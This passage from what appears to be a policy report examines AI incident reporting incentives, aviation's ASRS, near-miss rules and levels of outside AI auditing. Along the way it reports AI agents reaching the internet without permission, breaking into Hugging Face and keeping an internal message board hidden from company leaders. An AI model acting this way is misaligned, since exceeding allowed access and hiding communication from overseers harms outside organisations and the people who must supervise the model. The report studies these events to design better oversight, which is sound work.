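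The chance of discovery also varies from one event to another. Hugging Face noticed the July 2026 break-in and announced it before OpenAI had linked it to its own agents. Outsiders had little chance of noticing the internal message board that OpenAI's agents had been using to communicate since May. If the chance of discovery for such an event were 1%, the fine would have to exceed $495 million for reporting to make financial sense.

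The model leaves out several things that favour reporting. Some people report because they think they ought to, and some companies value a reputation for candour. A developer also deals with the same regulator for years, and a regulator that discovers one hidden incident may doubt the developer's later reports. Anthropic published its three incidents in July without a legal duty to do so, which the base case cannot explain. But OpenAI had made a similar admission first, which probably made Anthropic's less embarrassing.

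The model also leaves out reasons to stay silent. The manager who has to approve a report could lose their job over a failure that would barely affect the company. The model also assumes that the company already knows about the failure, but a duty to report known failures gives companies a reason not to look for them. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) warn that firms may deliberately keep fewer records if they fear that incident reports will end up in court. Heavier fines for concealment could have the same effect unless the law also requires companies to monitor their systems.

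Leniency also weakens deterrence. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, people commit a harmful act whenever they gain more from it than the smaller of the penalty for reporting it and the expected penalty for staying silent. A full amnesty sets the penalty for reporting to zero and so removes the official deterrent. The prospect of public exposure would still discourage carelessness, but confidentiality weakens that too. A regulator that offers both immunity and secrecy should receive more reports, but it gives up much of its power to discourage the failures themselves.

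### Companies that turn themselves in

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tried a discount of this kind. Under its Audit Policy, it lowers punitive fines for firms that discover, promptly disclose and correct their own violations. The agency has cited the policy's record as a success. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) questioned this in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*. They compared the violations that firms disclosed with those that ordinary enforcement detected, and found that the typical disclosed violation was relatively minor.

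*Corporate self policing and the environment* compares all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 known violators that did not use it. The companies that disclosed tended to be large, and were more likely to disclose reporting violations than more serious emissions or permit violations.

This is roughly what the model predicts. A firm that admits a paperwork violation risks little beyond the fine, so a discount on it makes reporting worthwhile. A firm that admits to poisoning a river also faces lawsuits and public anger, which the discount does not reduce. Voluntary disclosures can therefore make an industry's violations look less serious to an overseer than they are.

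The evidence is less clear on whether a greater chance of discovery produces more disclosure. The study of the 551 disclosing companies found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy, and concluded that agencies can do relatively little to encourage self-policing. But other research by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel suggests that regulators had to commit substantial enforcement resources before firms would take part. The findings may differ because firms respond to how likely they think they are to get caught, which the number of inspections measures poorly.

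A company that discloses its own failures may deserve more trust from overseers. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators shifted enforcement resources away from firms that disclosed voluntarily. This lighter treatment seemed justified because, on average, firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance.

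In an earlier version of their paper, Toffel and Short found that after committing to self-policing, facilities with clean compliance records had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. They found no such evidence for facilities with worse records. Disclosure was thus a reliable signal mainly from the facilities that regulators had least reason to worry about. AI regulators can't yet sort developers this way, because no developer has a long record under SB 53.

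### Silence when nobody threatens punishment

Fear of penalties cannot explain all under-reporting. Doctors who report a suspected side effect of a drug are usually not admitting a mistake, and in many countries such reports are voluntary. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting systems. In the median study, 94% of reactions had not been reported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

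Serious reactions were reported only somewhat more often. In five studies of general practice, the median rate of under-reporting was 80% for serious reactions and 95% for all reactions. In five hospital studies, the median was 95% even for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes Canadian research on toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin blisters and peels away. Of 674 episodes over six years, only 4%, or about 27, reached the national monitoring programme. The same review cites an Australian hospital where 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report, so low reporting is not inevitable.

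The model can account for this silence, because reporting takes a busy doctor's time and staying silent carries no penalty. With F and k both at zero, even a few minutes of form-filling can be enough to deter a report. Underreporting was also strongly linked to professionals' knowledge and attitudes in an earlier review, which *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) set out to update. Promising immunity to AI developers' staff would therefore not be enough to make them report, since an engineer who sees an agent do something odd at the end of a long day loses nothing by going home without reporting it.

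Even sparse reports have some value. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* notes that reporting systems can reveal rare and unexpected reactions that clinical trials missed, and that many safety signals begin with one clinician's decision to report. A few reports may show that a hazard exists, but not how common it is.

Few reports can also mean that people are afraid. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, studied drug errors in eight units at two urban teaching hospitals, expecting the better-led units to have fewer. For six months, investigators looked for errors through daily chart reviews, unit visits and confidential staff reports, and found between 2.3 and 23.7 per thousand patient-days, depending on the unit. Units whose members rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had *more* detected errors,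 with a correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly).

Edmondson's explanation is that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report errors. The correlation between coaching and errors supports this. It was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31, which was not statistically significant, for those that chart reviews also found. Drug harm that involved no human error showed no relationship with leadership. A second researcher, who had not seen the error counts or the survey, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates, with one exception. A nurse in the most authoritarian unit who had hurt a patient said that the manager made her feel "on trial".

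Eight units is a small sample, and Edmondson acknowledges that the data cannot separate the errors staff made from the errors investigators detected. An AI regulator has the same difficulty. If one developer reports 40 incidents and its rival reports two, the rival may be safer, less candid or less thorough in looking for them. Investigating only the developer that reported 40 would give both companies a reason to report fewer next time.

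### How aviation persuades people to report

American aviation's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) was designed to avoid many of these obstacles. Flying's *ASRS* traces the system to the 1974 crash of TWA Flight 514. The crash investigation revealed that people in the industry were not sharing safety information, according to AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide for pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, launched a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. Four months later it arranged for NASA to receive and analyse the reports, because it expected people to report more freely to an organisation that could not punish them.

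A circular, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), describes what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else describes an event or hazard on a form. The reporter's identity and contact details go on a separate strip.
2. NASA screens the report. It passes reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the FAA, in both cases with the names left in.
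3. For all other reports, NASA can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions. It then stamps the strip with the time and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
4. NASA deletes everything that could identify the reporter or other people in the report. It promptly alerts the FAA to any urgent hazard once it has done so.
5. NASA publishes its findings for the public, the industry and the FAA.

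The FAA promises not to ask NASA for identifying information. A federal regulation also bars it from using the reports in enforcement, except in cases of crimes or accidents. According to the circular, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it.

Pilots need the returned strip in case the FAA hears of the same event from someone else. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke the rules, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's certificate if the pilot can prove they reported the event to NASA within 10 days. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

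In the model, removing names brings the cost of exposure close to zero, and the ban on using reports in enforcement does the same for r. The waiver adds an incentive to report, which grows with pilots' fear of getting caught. AOPA acknowledges that pilots often file to obtain the waiver, so the system does not depend on altruism, but its reports probably over-represent events that could get a pilot into trouble. The exceptions deny protection to pilots who break rules deliberately, which limits the damage to deterrence.

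By contrast, airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to the authorities under their own names, and a report to NASA does not remove that duty. The NTSB investigates accidents to establish their causes, although it has no regulatory power over airlines. The division between mandatory and voluntary reporting reflects how easy each kind of event is to hide. A crash leaves wreckage and witnesses, so a company that failed to report one would almost certainly get caught. But when two pilots notice and correct a wrong altitude, they may be the only people who know about it, and officials will then learn of it only if the pilots have a reason to tell them.

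By 2023, ASRS had received more than two million reports, or about 40,000 a year on average. Wei and Heim consider it the gold standard for voluntary systems run by an agency without regulatory powers, and cite evidence that it has revealed hazards not known from other sources.

Copying ASRS has proved difficult. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar system for close calls on the railways, also run by NASA. Only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim attribute part of ASRS's success to the FAA's early work with the aviation industry on its design. The railway system also depended on companies agreeing to join, whereas any pilot can send NASA a form.

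### Seven design choices and nine industries

Wei and Heim break the design of a reporting system into seven choices, which they call dimensions. The table lists the options they identify and shows how the framework applies to ASRS and to incident reports under SB 53.

| Dimension | Options | ASRS | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from incidents, or accountability for harm | Learning | Elements of both |
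| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, staff, companies, third parties or governments; to companies, databases or agencies | Mostly aviation staff, to NASA | Developers and members of the public, to Cal OES |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Safety, and security where someone steals or alters a model's weights |
| How far the risk has materialised | Hazard, exposed hazard, near miss or harm | Hazards and near misses | Mostly harm |
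| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | NASA removes names | Confidential, but the office knows the developer |
| Action after a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Published findings | Possible sharing within government; anonymised yearly summary |

The choices made in designing a reporting system constrain one another. Anonymity is hard to combine with penalties, because officials cannot fine someone after deleting their name. Near-miss reporting mostly suits systems meant for learning, because a near miss causes no harm that anyone could be held responsible for.

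Wei and Heim drew on nine American industries but classified individual reporting systems from only seven, because reporting in healthcare and workplace safety is so decentralised.

| Industry | Notable features of its reporting |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Operators must report to the national regulator; the International Atomic Energy Agency runs three systems through which countries learn from one another |
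| Aviation | Regulators and non-regulators run parallel systems |
| Pesticides | Farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison centres all contribute, and information passes from local to national level |
| Pharmaceuticals | Patients and doctors report voluntarily; manufacturers of medical devices must report |
| Cybersecurity | 22 federal agencies impose at least 45 requirements, some of them duplicates |
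| Dams | Independent databases collect material from government programmes, engineers and professional bodies |
| Rail | A close copy of ASRS attracted few companies |
| Workplace safety | Individual employers do much of the reporting |
| Healthcare | Hospitals run their own systems but must report severe incidents to state agencies |

The pesticide system may be the most relevant to widely used AI products. Pesticides can harm people far from the farm, and no single party sees all the harm. General-purpose models likewise pass through many companies before they reach a user, so Wei and Heim suggest several reporting channels for different groups. Several channels matter less for the risks that concern frontier regulators most. If an agent escapes from a test environment, for example, one developer may hold all the evidence, and a public hotline would not help.

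### What a legal duty adds

Mandatory reporting can produce a lot of information when companies can tell which events they must report. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers, which must report by law, account for 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database. They also cite Kesari's finding that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%. Companies may have protected their data better because they knew they would have to report a breach.

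Companies also exploit loopholes and unclear reporting rules. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification, and companies then failed to report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. US regulators had not made clear which documents about safety defects car manufacturers had to hand over, and manufacturers took advantage of this. Some gave investigators confusing answers or denied that a problem affected safety, and one later issued a voluntary recall for the defects in question.

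A legal duty to report introduces a penalty for staying silent, but this has little effect when the chance of being caught is close to zero. Mandates therefore work best for events that leave evidence outside the company. For other events, a duty may still influence companies that intend to obey the law, because their lawyers can no longer treat disclosure as optional. A careless or secretive developer would need another reason to comply, such as a realistic chance of inspection.

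Voluntary systems can gather information that no legislature thought to ask for, but those who volunteer may be unrepresentative, as the environmental disclosures showed. Voluntary and mandatory systems can operate side by side, as they do in aviation.

### Should developers have to report near misses?

Near misses are far more common than accidents, so they offer more opportunities to learn. Wei and Heim cite one hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. Wei and Heim say near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary but could be mandatory. They find a consensus that people who report their own near misses should not be punished, because nobody was harmed.

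The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, argues that companies should generally share information about near misses voluntarily. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes this kind of information sharing, in which companies and others continually exchange what they have learned, from incident reporting, in which a specific event triggers a formal notice to the authorities.

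The Forum warns that reports could overwhelm officials, and that companies would interpret vague definitions differently, so their figures would not be comparable. A broad duty to report could also discourage companies from telling other developers about near misses, if doing so exposed them to a reporting obligation. Short deadlines might force companies to report before they understood what had happened.

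In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Forum reports that the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but it does not describe any of them.

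Because the scheme is voluntary, a company can decline to join, or join and withhold its most embarrassing near misses. xAI, a frontier developer under SB 53, is not among the six companies in the pilot. Government agencies do not take part either. The Forum says it is exploring ways to share information with them, but for now an oversight body could learn nothing from the scheme even if it worked perfectly.

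The Forum published its brief on May 12, 2026, two weeks before an OpenAI agent first reached the internet without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic were both in the sharing pilot, but Anthropic searched its own logs only when prompted by OpenAI's public announcement in July. This suggests that the voluntary channel did not carry the warning in time. It does not show that OpenAI withheld a known near miss, since its leaders had not understood the significance of the early signs.

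The Forum's objections apply mainly to broad or vague duties. Lawmakers could require reports of a few clearly defined near misses, such as an agent entering another organisation's systems, and leave the rest to voluntary channels. They could also penalise failing to report a near miss but not the near miss itself, which in the model keeps r at zero and F positive. Keeping reports confidential would reduce k. To protect information sharing, lawmakers could specify that the underlying event triggers a duty to report but discussing it in the Forum does not. Similarly, in aviation, the FAA cannot use a pilot's report to NASA for enforcement, but it can act on what it learns elsewhere.

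### One body or two?

An agency that learns from incidents wants companies to speak freely, while an agency that imposes penalties wants evidence it can use against them. Wei and Heim find that few reporting systems try to do both, because the two goals call for opposite choices on anonymity and sanctions. They suggest that policymakers who want both may have to build separate systems.

Agencies without regulatory powers have two advantages in collecting reports. People find it easier to trust an agency that cannot punish them, and such an agency has less reason to avoid bad news. A regulator may do little to encourage reports because it fears that a surge of them will make its own supervision look poor.

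Separation also has drawbacks. A learning body that deletes names cannot tell the regulator that one company accounts for half of its reports, and it may be unable to reopen a case when new evidence appears. ASRS handles the most serious cases by passing on reports of crimes and accidents with the names intact, but this depends on clear categories. Companies may also face overlapping demands from several agencies, as in cybersecurity. One remedy is a single place to report. Companies report oil spills, rail accidents and other events to the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which sends each report to the right agency.

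California has only partly separated collecting reports from seeking penalties, because Cal OES may pass reports to other state agencies. A developer can't be sure that a candid report will never reach the Attorney General, who seeks the penalties. The state could reassure developers with a rule like aviation's, under which a report could not be used as evidence against the company that filed it, but prosecutors could still use evidence from other sources.

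### Where the comparison with aviation fails

ASRS protects people partly because a report of a pilot straying from an assigned altitude could describe any of thousands of American pilots. But only a handful of companies train frontier models. If an official report described an unnamed developer whose agents broke into a model-sharing platform during a hacking test, every reader would know which company it was. Officials could combine incidents or delay publication, but both would make the lessons less useful. However, persuading six developers to take part should be easier than persuading 800 railroads.

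Rivalry is another obstacle. An airline gains little commercially from learning of a fault in a competitor's landing gear, and if it flies the same aircraft, it urgently needs to know. A report of an AI near miss, however, might show competitors what an unreleased model can do or how its developer trains it. Wei and Heim note that developers have been reluctant to share such technical information, although investigators may need it to explain an incident. Competition law also complicates sharing, and the Forum had to design its agreement with antitrust rules in mind.

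Aviation and AI also have different institutions. ASRS takes reports from individuals, and labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions. Wei and Heim also note that the FAA's programmes depend on close collaboration with airlines. Similarly close relationships between AI companies and their regulators could lead to capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the industry's interests.

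The most serious difference is intent. ASRS protects pilots who break rules inadvertently, and most of what it covers is slips and misunderstandings. Many failures at an AI company may begin with a decision, such as shortening a test to meet a launch date or giving an agent more access than it needs. OpenAI chose to run its agents without the safeguards it applies to public products, though it did not intend them to attack Hugging Face. Under aviation's conditions, its lawyers could argue that the break-in was inadvertent, and a regulator could answer that the company deliberately ran the agents without those safeguards.

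If lawmakers extended immunity to decisions of this kind, a company could take a risk to gain a competitive advantage, then report the consequences and escape any penalty. If they excluded such decisions, companies might not report the resulting incidents. One compromise would protect the company's account of what its agents did, but let the regulator penalise the decision to run them that way if it could prove that decision from other evidence.

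## What can an outside audit establish?

A regulator that doubts a company's own reports can ask an outsider to check them. But outside assessments of AI companies differ greatly in what they examine, and a company can do well in one and fail another.

### Four kinds of assessment

In a model evaluation, outsiders test what a model can do, such as whether it can write working attack code, and whether its safeguards hold. In claim verification, they check whether the evidence supports something the developer has stated. A compliance review compares the developer's conduct with its own safety framework. An organisational audit covers the whole company, including models it has not released.

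| Assessment | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | What can this model do, and do its safeguards hold? | The model, ideally including a version without safeguards |
| Claim verification | Does the evidence support the developer's statement? | Test methods, raw results and a chance to repeat the tests |
| Compliance review | Did staff do what the safety framework promises? | Decision records, logs and interviews |
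| Organisational audit | Does the company as a whole manage its risks? | All of the above for every important system, plus records of security and computing use |

METR's May review of an Anthropic risk report is an example of claim verification (METR, 2026). In the report, published in February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, partly on the basis of an internal survey of how staff used Opus 4.6. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including its own tests.

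Anthropic's conclusion therefore held up, although the argument for it did not. The flawed argument should matter to an overseer because the same reasoning could support a false conclusion about the next model. METR also had material that ordinary readers lacked. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied an internal review of the report, some results of its internal monitoring and the survey questions.

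The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three ways to confirm a developer's results: repeating the tests, reviewing whether they measure the right thing, and tracing the reasoning from results to conclusions. Each catches different mistakes. Repeating a test can expose a scoring error, but it won't reveal that a test of bioweapons ability really measures general knowledge of microbiology.

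Officials also can't conclude from a compliance review that a model is safe. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) distinguishes compliance from adequacy, which is whether the framework and the company's use of it are good enough to control the risks. A developer that promises to test each model once, and does so, complies with its framework even if one test is far too few.

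Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue for auditing whole companies because an accurate finding about one part can give a false impression of the rest. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen:

- The auditor examines the flagship product and misses a riskier model elsewhere in the company.
- The company changes a filter, a tool or another setting, so the system in use no longer matches the one the auditor tested.
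- Components that are safe separately become dangerous together.
- The public product is secure, but the systems that store the model's weights are not.

An audit of OpenAI's public products in the spring of 2026 could have been fully accurate and still missed the internal research model behind most of the July break-in. Anthropic's incidents fit the third description, because the hacking tests were harmless until they ran on machines connected to the internet.

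### What an auditor misses without access

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence think tank RUSI with support from Google, defines three levels of access that an auditor can have to a model. With black-box access, the auditor can only send the model queries and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it assigned to possible words, and may let the auditor train the model further on chosen examples. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, the internal computations and the training data.

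An auditor who can only query a model learns only how it responds to the prompts they thought to try. If the model refuses to help with a cyberattack, it may lack the ability, or a safeguard may have blocked the answer. An auditor who can retrain the model or switch off its safeguards has a better chance of telling which. White-box access, which lets an auditor examine the model's internals, also helps explain its behavior. Hurel and colleagues cite research by Stephen Casper and others, who argue that explanations based only on a model's inputs and outputs may misidentify the causes of its behavior.

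An auditor needs documents and interviews to find out who approved a model's use, or whether anyone read the alerts it set off, because even complete access to the model would not show this. Policies and organisation charts show how a company means to govern itself, internal reports and decision records show what it decided, and interviews can reveal that staff routinely do something else.

Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have not raised with senior managers. An auditor who interviewed the right team at OpenAI in June, for example, might have learned of the agents' message board before the company's leaders did. But employees may hold back because they fear retaliation, expect nothing to change or stand to gain financially from a launch.

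An auditor who leaves after a few weeks cannot see what changes afterwards. Continuing access solves this problem and can also help the auditor answer a more basic question, whether the company has disclosed all its models. Brundage and colleagues recommend compute accounting, in which an auditor tracks how the company used its computing power and looks for use that the disclosed models do not explain. This is technically difficult, so in shorter audits the auditor will probably have to take the company's word.

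### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits vary so much that readers need to know how far to trust each one. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The cost figures are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | Scope and access | Assumption about the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | One system: queries to several versions, some with safeguards off; selected documents; a few key staff | Its statements are largely true |
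| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | One or more systems and wider company practice: a partial view of model internals, test logs, decision records, past incidents, interviews across departments | It is not actively deceiving the auditor, and the areas sampled are typical |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The whole company: full access to all models, relevant staff and internal communications, with continuous monitoring | It may conceal things, but it has not compromised the monitoring |
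| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The whole company, plus short-notice inspections and tests of the hardware | It may be trying to deceive the auditor, with ample resources |

The levels describe how confident the auditor is, not how well the company performed, so an auditor could reach AAL-3 and conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors can find honest mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to detect fraud.

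Few existing assessments reach even AAL-1, the lowest level on the scale. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users at the end of 2025. They count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by its models, among the first AAL-1 audits. Only the most thorough external evaluations of AI labs are similar to AAL-1, although Fortune (2026) compared it to such evaluations in general.

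Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI because auditors can already do it and it provides better evidence than a company's self-assessment. Developers of the most advanced models should, in their view, move up to AAL-2 soon, because mistakes about those models could do the most damage and auditors at AAL-2 rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves. As an illustration, they suggest applying AAL-2 to any company that in the past year has produced a system within three months of the state of the art.

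In January they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of 2026, if companies and auditors agreed on methods and on ways to protect trade secrets. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but both dates are uncertain and depend on heavy investment. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in more auditing, but the paper says plainly that an auditor can detect little at AAL-1.

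### One claim examined at each level

Suppose a developer states that it follows its safety framework whenever its staff use a new model internally. Before each internal deployment, the framework requires tests for dangerous abilities, approval from a named safety officer, and monitoring of what the model does. The developer made 400 such deployments last year, and staff skipped the approval in 20 of them.

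At AAL-1, the auditor spends three weeks on one model. The developer supplies its framework, an organisation chart and a signed statement that it followed the rules. The auditor interviews the safety officer and runs separate tests for dangerous abilities. This might reveal that the post of safety officer is vacant, or that the model can do something the developer's tests missed. If not, the auditor could conclude only that it found no sign that the developer had departed from the framework for this model. It would probably not notice the 20 missing approvals.

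At AAL-2, the auditor spends several months and looks beyond a single model. The auditor picks 30 of the 400 deployments at random and asks for the approval record of each. A sample of 30 has about an 80% chance of including at least one of the 20 bad cases, and a sample of 60 has a 96% chance. The auditor also repeats some of the developer's tests, asks engineers how approvals work in practice, and checks that the models it tested match the ones in use. It could then report that the developer usually followed its framework, and estimate how often it had not.

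That calculation holds only if the developer's list is complete. If the developer left out the 20 deployments and listed only the other 380, the auditor could check every entry and find nothing wrong.

At AAL-3, the auditor checks the developer's list of deployments against computing records, which show how much processing the developer's models used. If the listed deployments account for only 95% of the total, the auditor can ask about the rest, read internal messages and question any of the staff involved. The auditor could conclude that the developer had made no undisclosed deployment above a certain size, and could watch new approvals as they happened. A developer that had falsified its computing records might still escape detection.

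At AAL-4, the auditor treats those records as suspect too. Inspectors visit data centres at short notice and check hardware for tampering, separate teams independently verify the findings, and employees can earn a reward for revealing computing use that the company has hidden. The auditor could then conclude that even a developer with a strong motive to cheat had followed its framework. But that conclusion would cover only compliance, not whether tests, an approval and monitoring are enough to make internal use safe.

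### What Illinois will require

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the audit as the feature that separates SB 315 from the California and New York laws. Every large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to audit it each year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Illinois defines these companies by the same computing and revenue thresholds as California.

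The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to check compliance with one section of the Act. Under that section, a developer must publish and follow a safety framework, release a report with each new model and send the state regular summaries of any assessments it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. The framework has to cover internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The audit should therefore cover models the public never sees, but the Act does not require anyone to judge whether the framework is adequate.

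The Act's audit requirement is worded more narrowly than Skadden's description, which has the audit covering the Act's obligations in general. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, so an auditor need not check whether the company reported every incident. The framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, and the auditor can examine whether staff follow that procedure. But an overseer may learn little from the audit about incidents the company failed to report.

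The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not mention staff interviews or tests of the model. A determined auditor could argue that both are necessary and so approach AAL-2, but reading files could be enough to satisfy the wording.

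The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The developer receives the full report. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records law, so legislators may have expected officials to see some of them, but no clause clearly entitles officials to an unredacted report.

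A large developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum decide for themselves whether and when to bring in outsiders, and how much to show them. The Forum advises companies to provide only the necessary information and to protect training data and model weights. Outsiders may confirm the developer's results, test the model with their own methods or supply expertise that the company lacks, for example in biological weapons. The Forum's report does not cover auditing or checks on regulatory compliance.

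The voluntary approach can produce better technical evidence because specialists can attack a model's safeguards directly, but a company can decline an awkward assessment. Illinois removes that choice, though its auditors may never examine a model. Some companies have promised to go further than the Forum's report describes. By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to outside reviews of their compliance with their own frameworks.

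### The auditor as a security risk

Anything a developer shows an auditor can leak from the auditor. In August 2026, METR disclosed two attacks on its own systems. In one of them, in March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app written largely by AI (METR, 2026). A fault in the app silently turned off its login check. An attacker found the server, asked an agent to reveal its access key for a developer's models, and used the key for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR.

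METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally involve heavy use and many error messages. It was not paying for the credits and could not set a spending limit on the key. The key worked only for public models, and METR found no sign that the attacker had accessed anything else.

The second attack, in May, could have exposed sensitive data. Attackers who may have been seeking access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a route into a database of unpublished evaluation results. The database was meant to cover only non-sensitive models, but some sensitive model data had been added by mistake. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had probed the same route, but METR found no evidence that they had discovered the flaw or read any private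 data.

METR calls both incidents near misses. It has since hired a head of security, separated its public systems from its internal ones and added alerts for unusual spending.

Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks of outside access: theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities from its outputs, tampering, bypassing its safeguards, access that continues after it should have ended, stolen credentials, and accidental exposure. The last two describe what happened at METR. Hurel and colleagues match these risks to different kinds of access and propose controls, such as giving each assessor only what the task requires, for a limited time. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices, as companies do when they let a potential buyer examine their records.

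These controls answer much of the objection, particularly for compliance reviews. An auditor who wants to know whether a safety officer approved a deployment does not need the model's weights. But an auditor checking compliance would need to see documents with information such as release dates and internal incidents, which METR puts in its most sensitive category of data, above access to unreleased models. Strict controls can also weaken an audit, because an auditor who is not allowed to take notes will find it harder to compare what two departments said.

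An outside review can also improve security by finding weaknesses before an attacker does. But Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that outside parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020, so developers have reason to vet their auditors.

### Standards, cost and expertise

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist for financial audits, but few exist for AI safety. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in 2025 that tests of frontier models' abilities had no technical standards, which made results hard to compare. Hurel and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice commits developers to giving evaluators "sufficient access", a phrase with no agreed meaning.

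Safety frameworks are also often vague. Homewood and colleagues quote a version of Anthropic's framework under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. Anthropic could not break that promise, so an auditor could not usefully check it. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies specify what would trigger a consultation, and that reviewers turn the framework into a list of controls and check each one. Reviewers can also report which commitments are too vague to assess. Even without an agreed standard, this would help a regulator see which of a company's promises mean little.

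Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost a company at Illinois's $500 million threshold 0.2% of its revenue. Companies must also pay for the time managers, engineers and lawyers spend finding documents and answering questions. Homewood and colleagues warn that some of these costs are the same whatever the scope of the review, which would burden small developers more, though the revenue threshold exempts them. A large developer might still weigh the fee against the penalty, because a thorough audit could cost as much as the maximum fine for a first failure to have one.

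More funding cannot quickly produce more qualified auditors. Homewood and colleagues compared several types of firm and found none strong in every respect. The big accounting firms know how to review compliance and handle secrets but know little about frontier AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR have the technical knowledge but no experience of compliance reviews, and they received only a "medium" rating for handling sensitive information, a year before METR disclosed its breaches. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing the two, though shared responsibility can make it unclear who should answer for a mistake. Pairing also does little to relieve the shortage, because every team would still need some of the same few specialists.

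### Old findings and good paperwork

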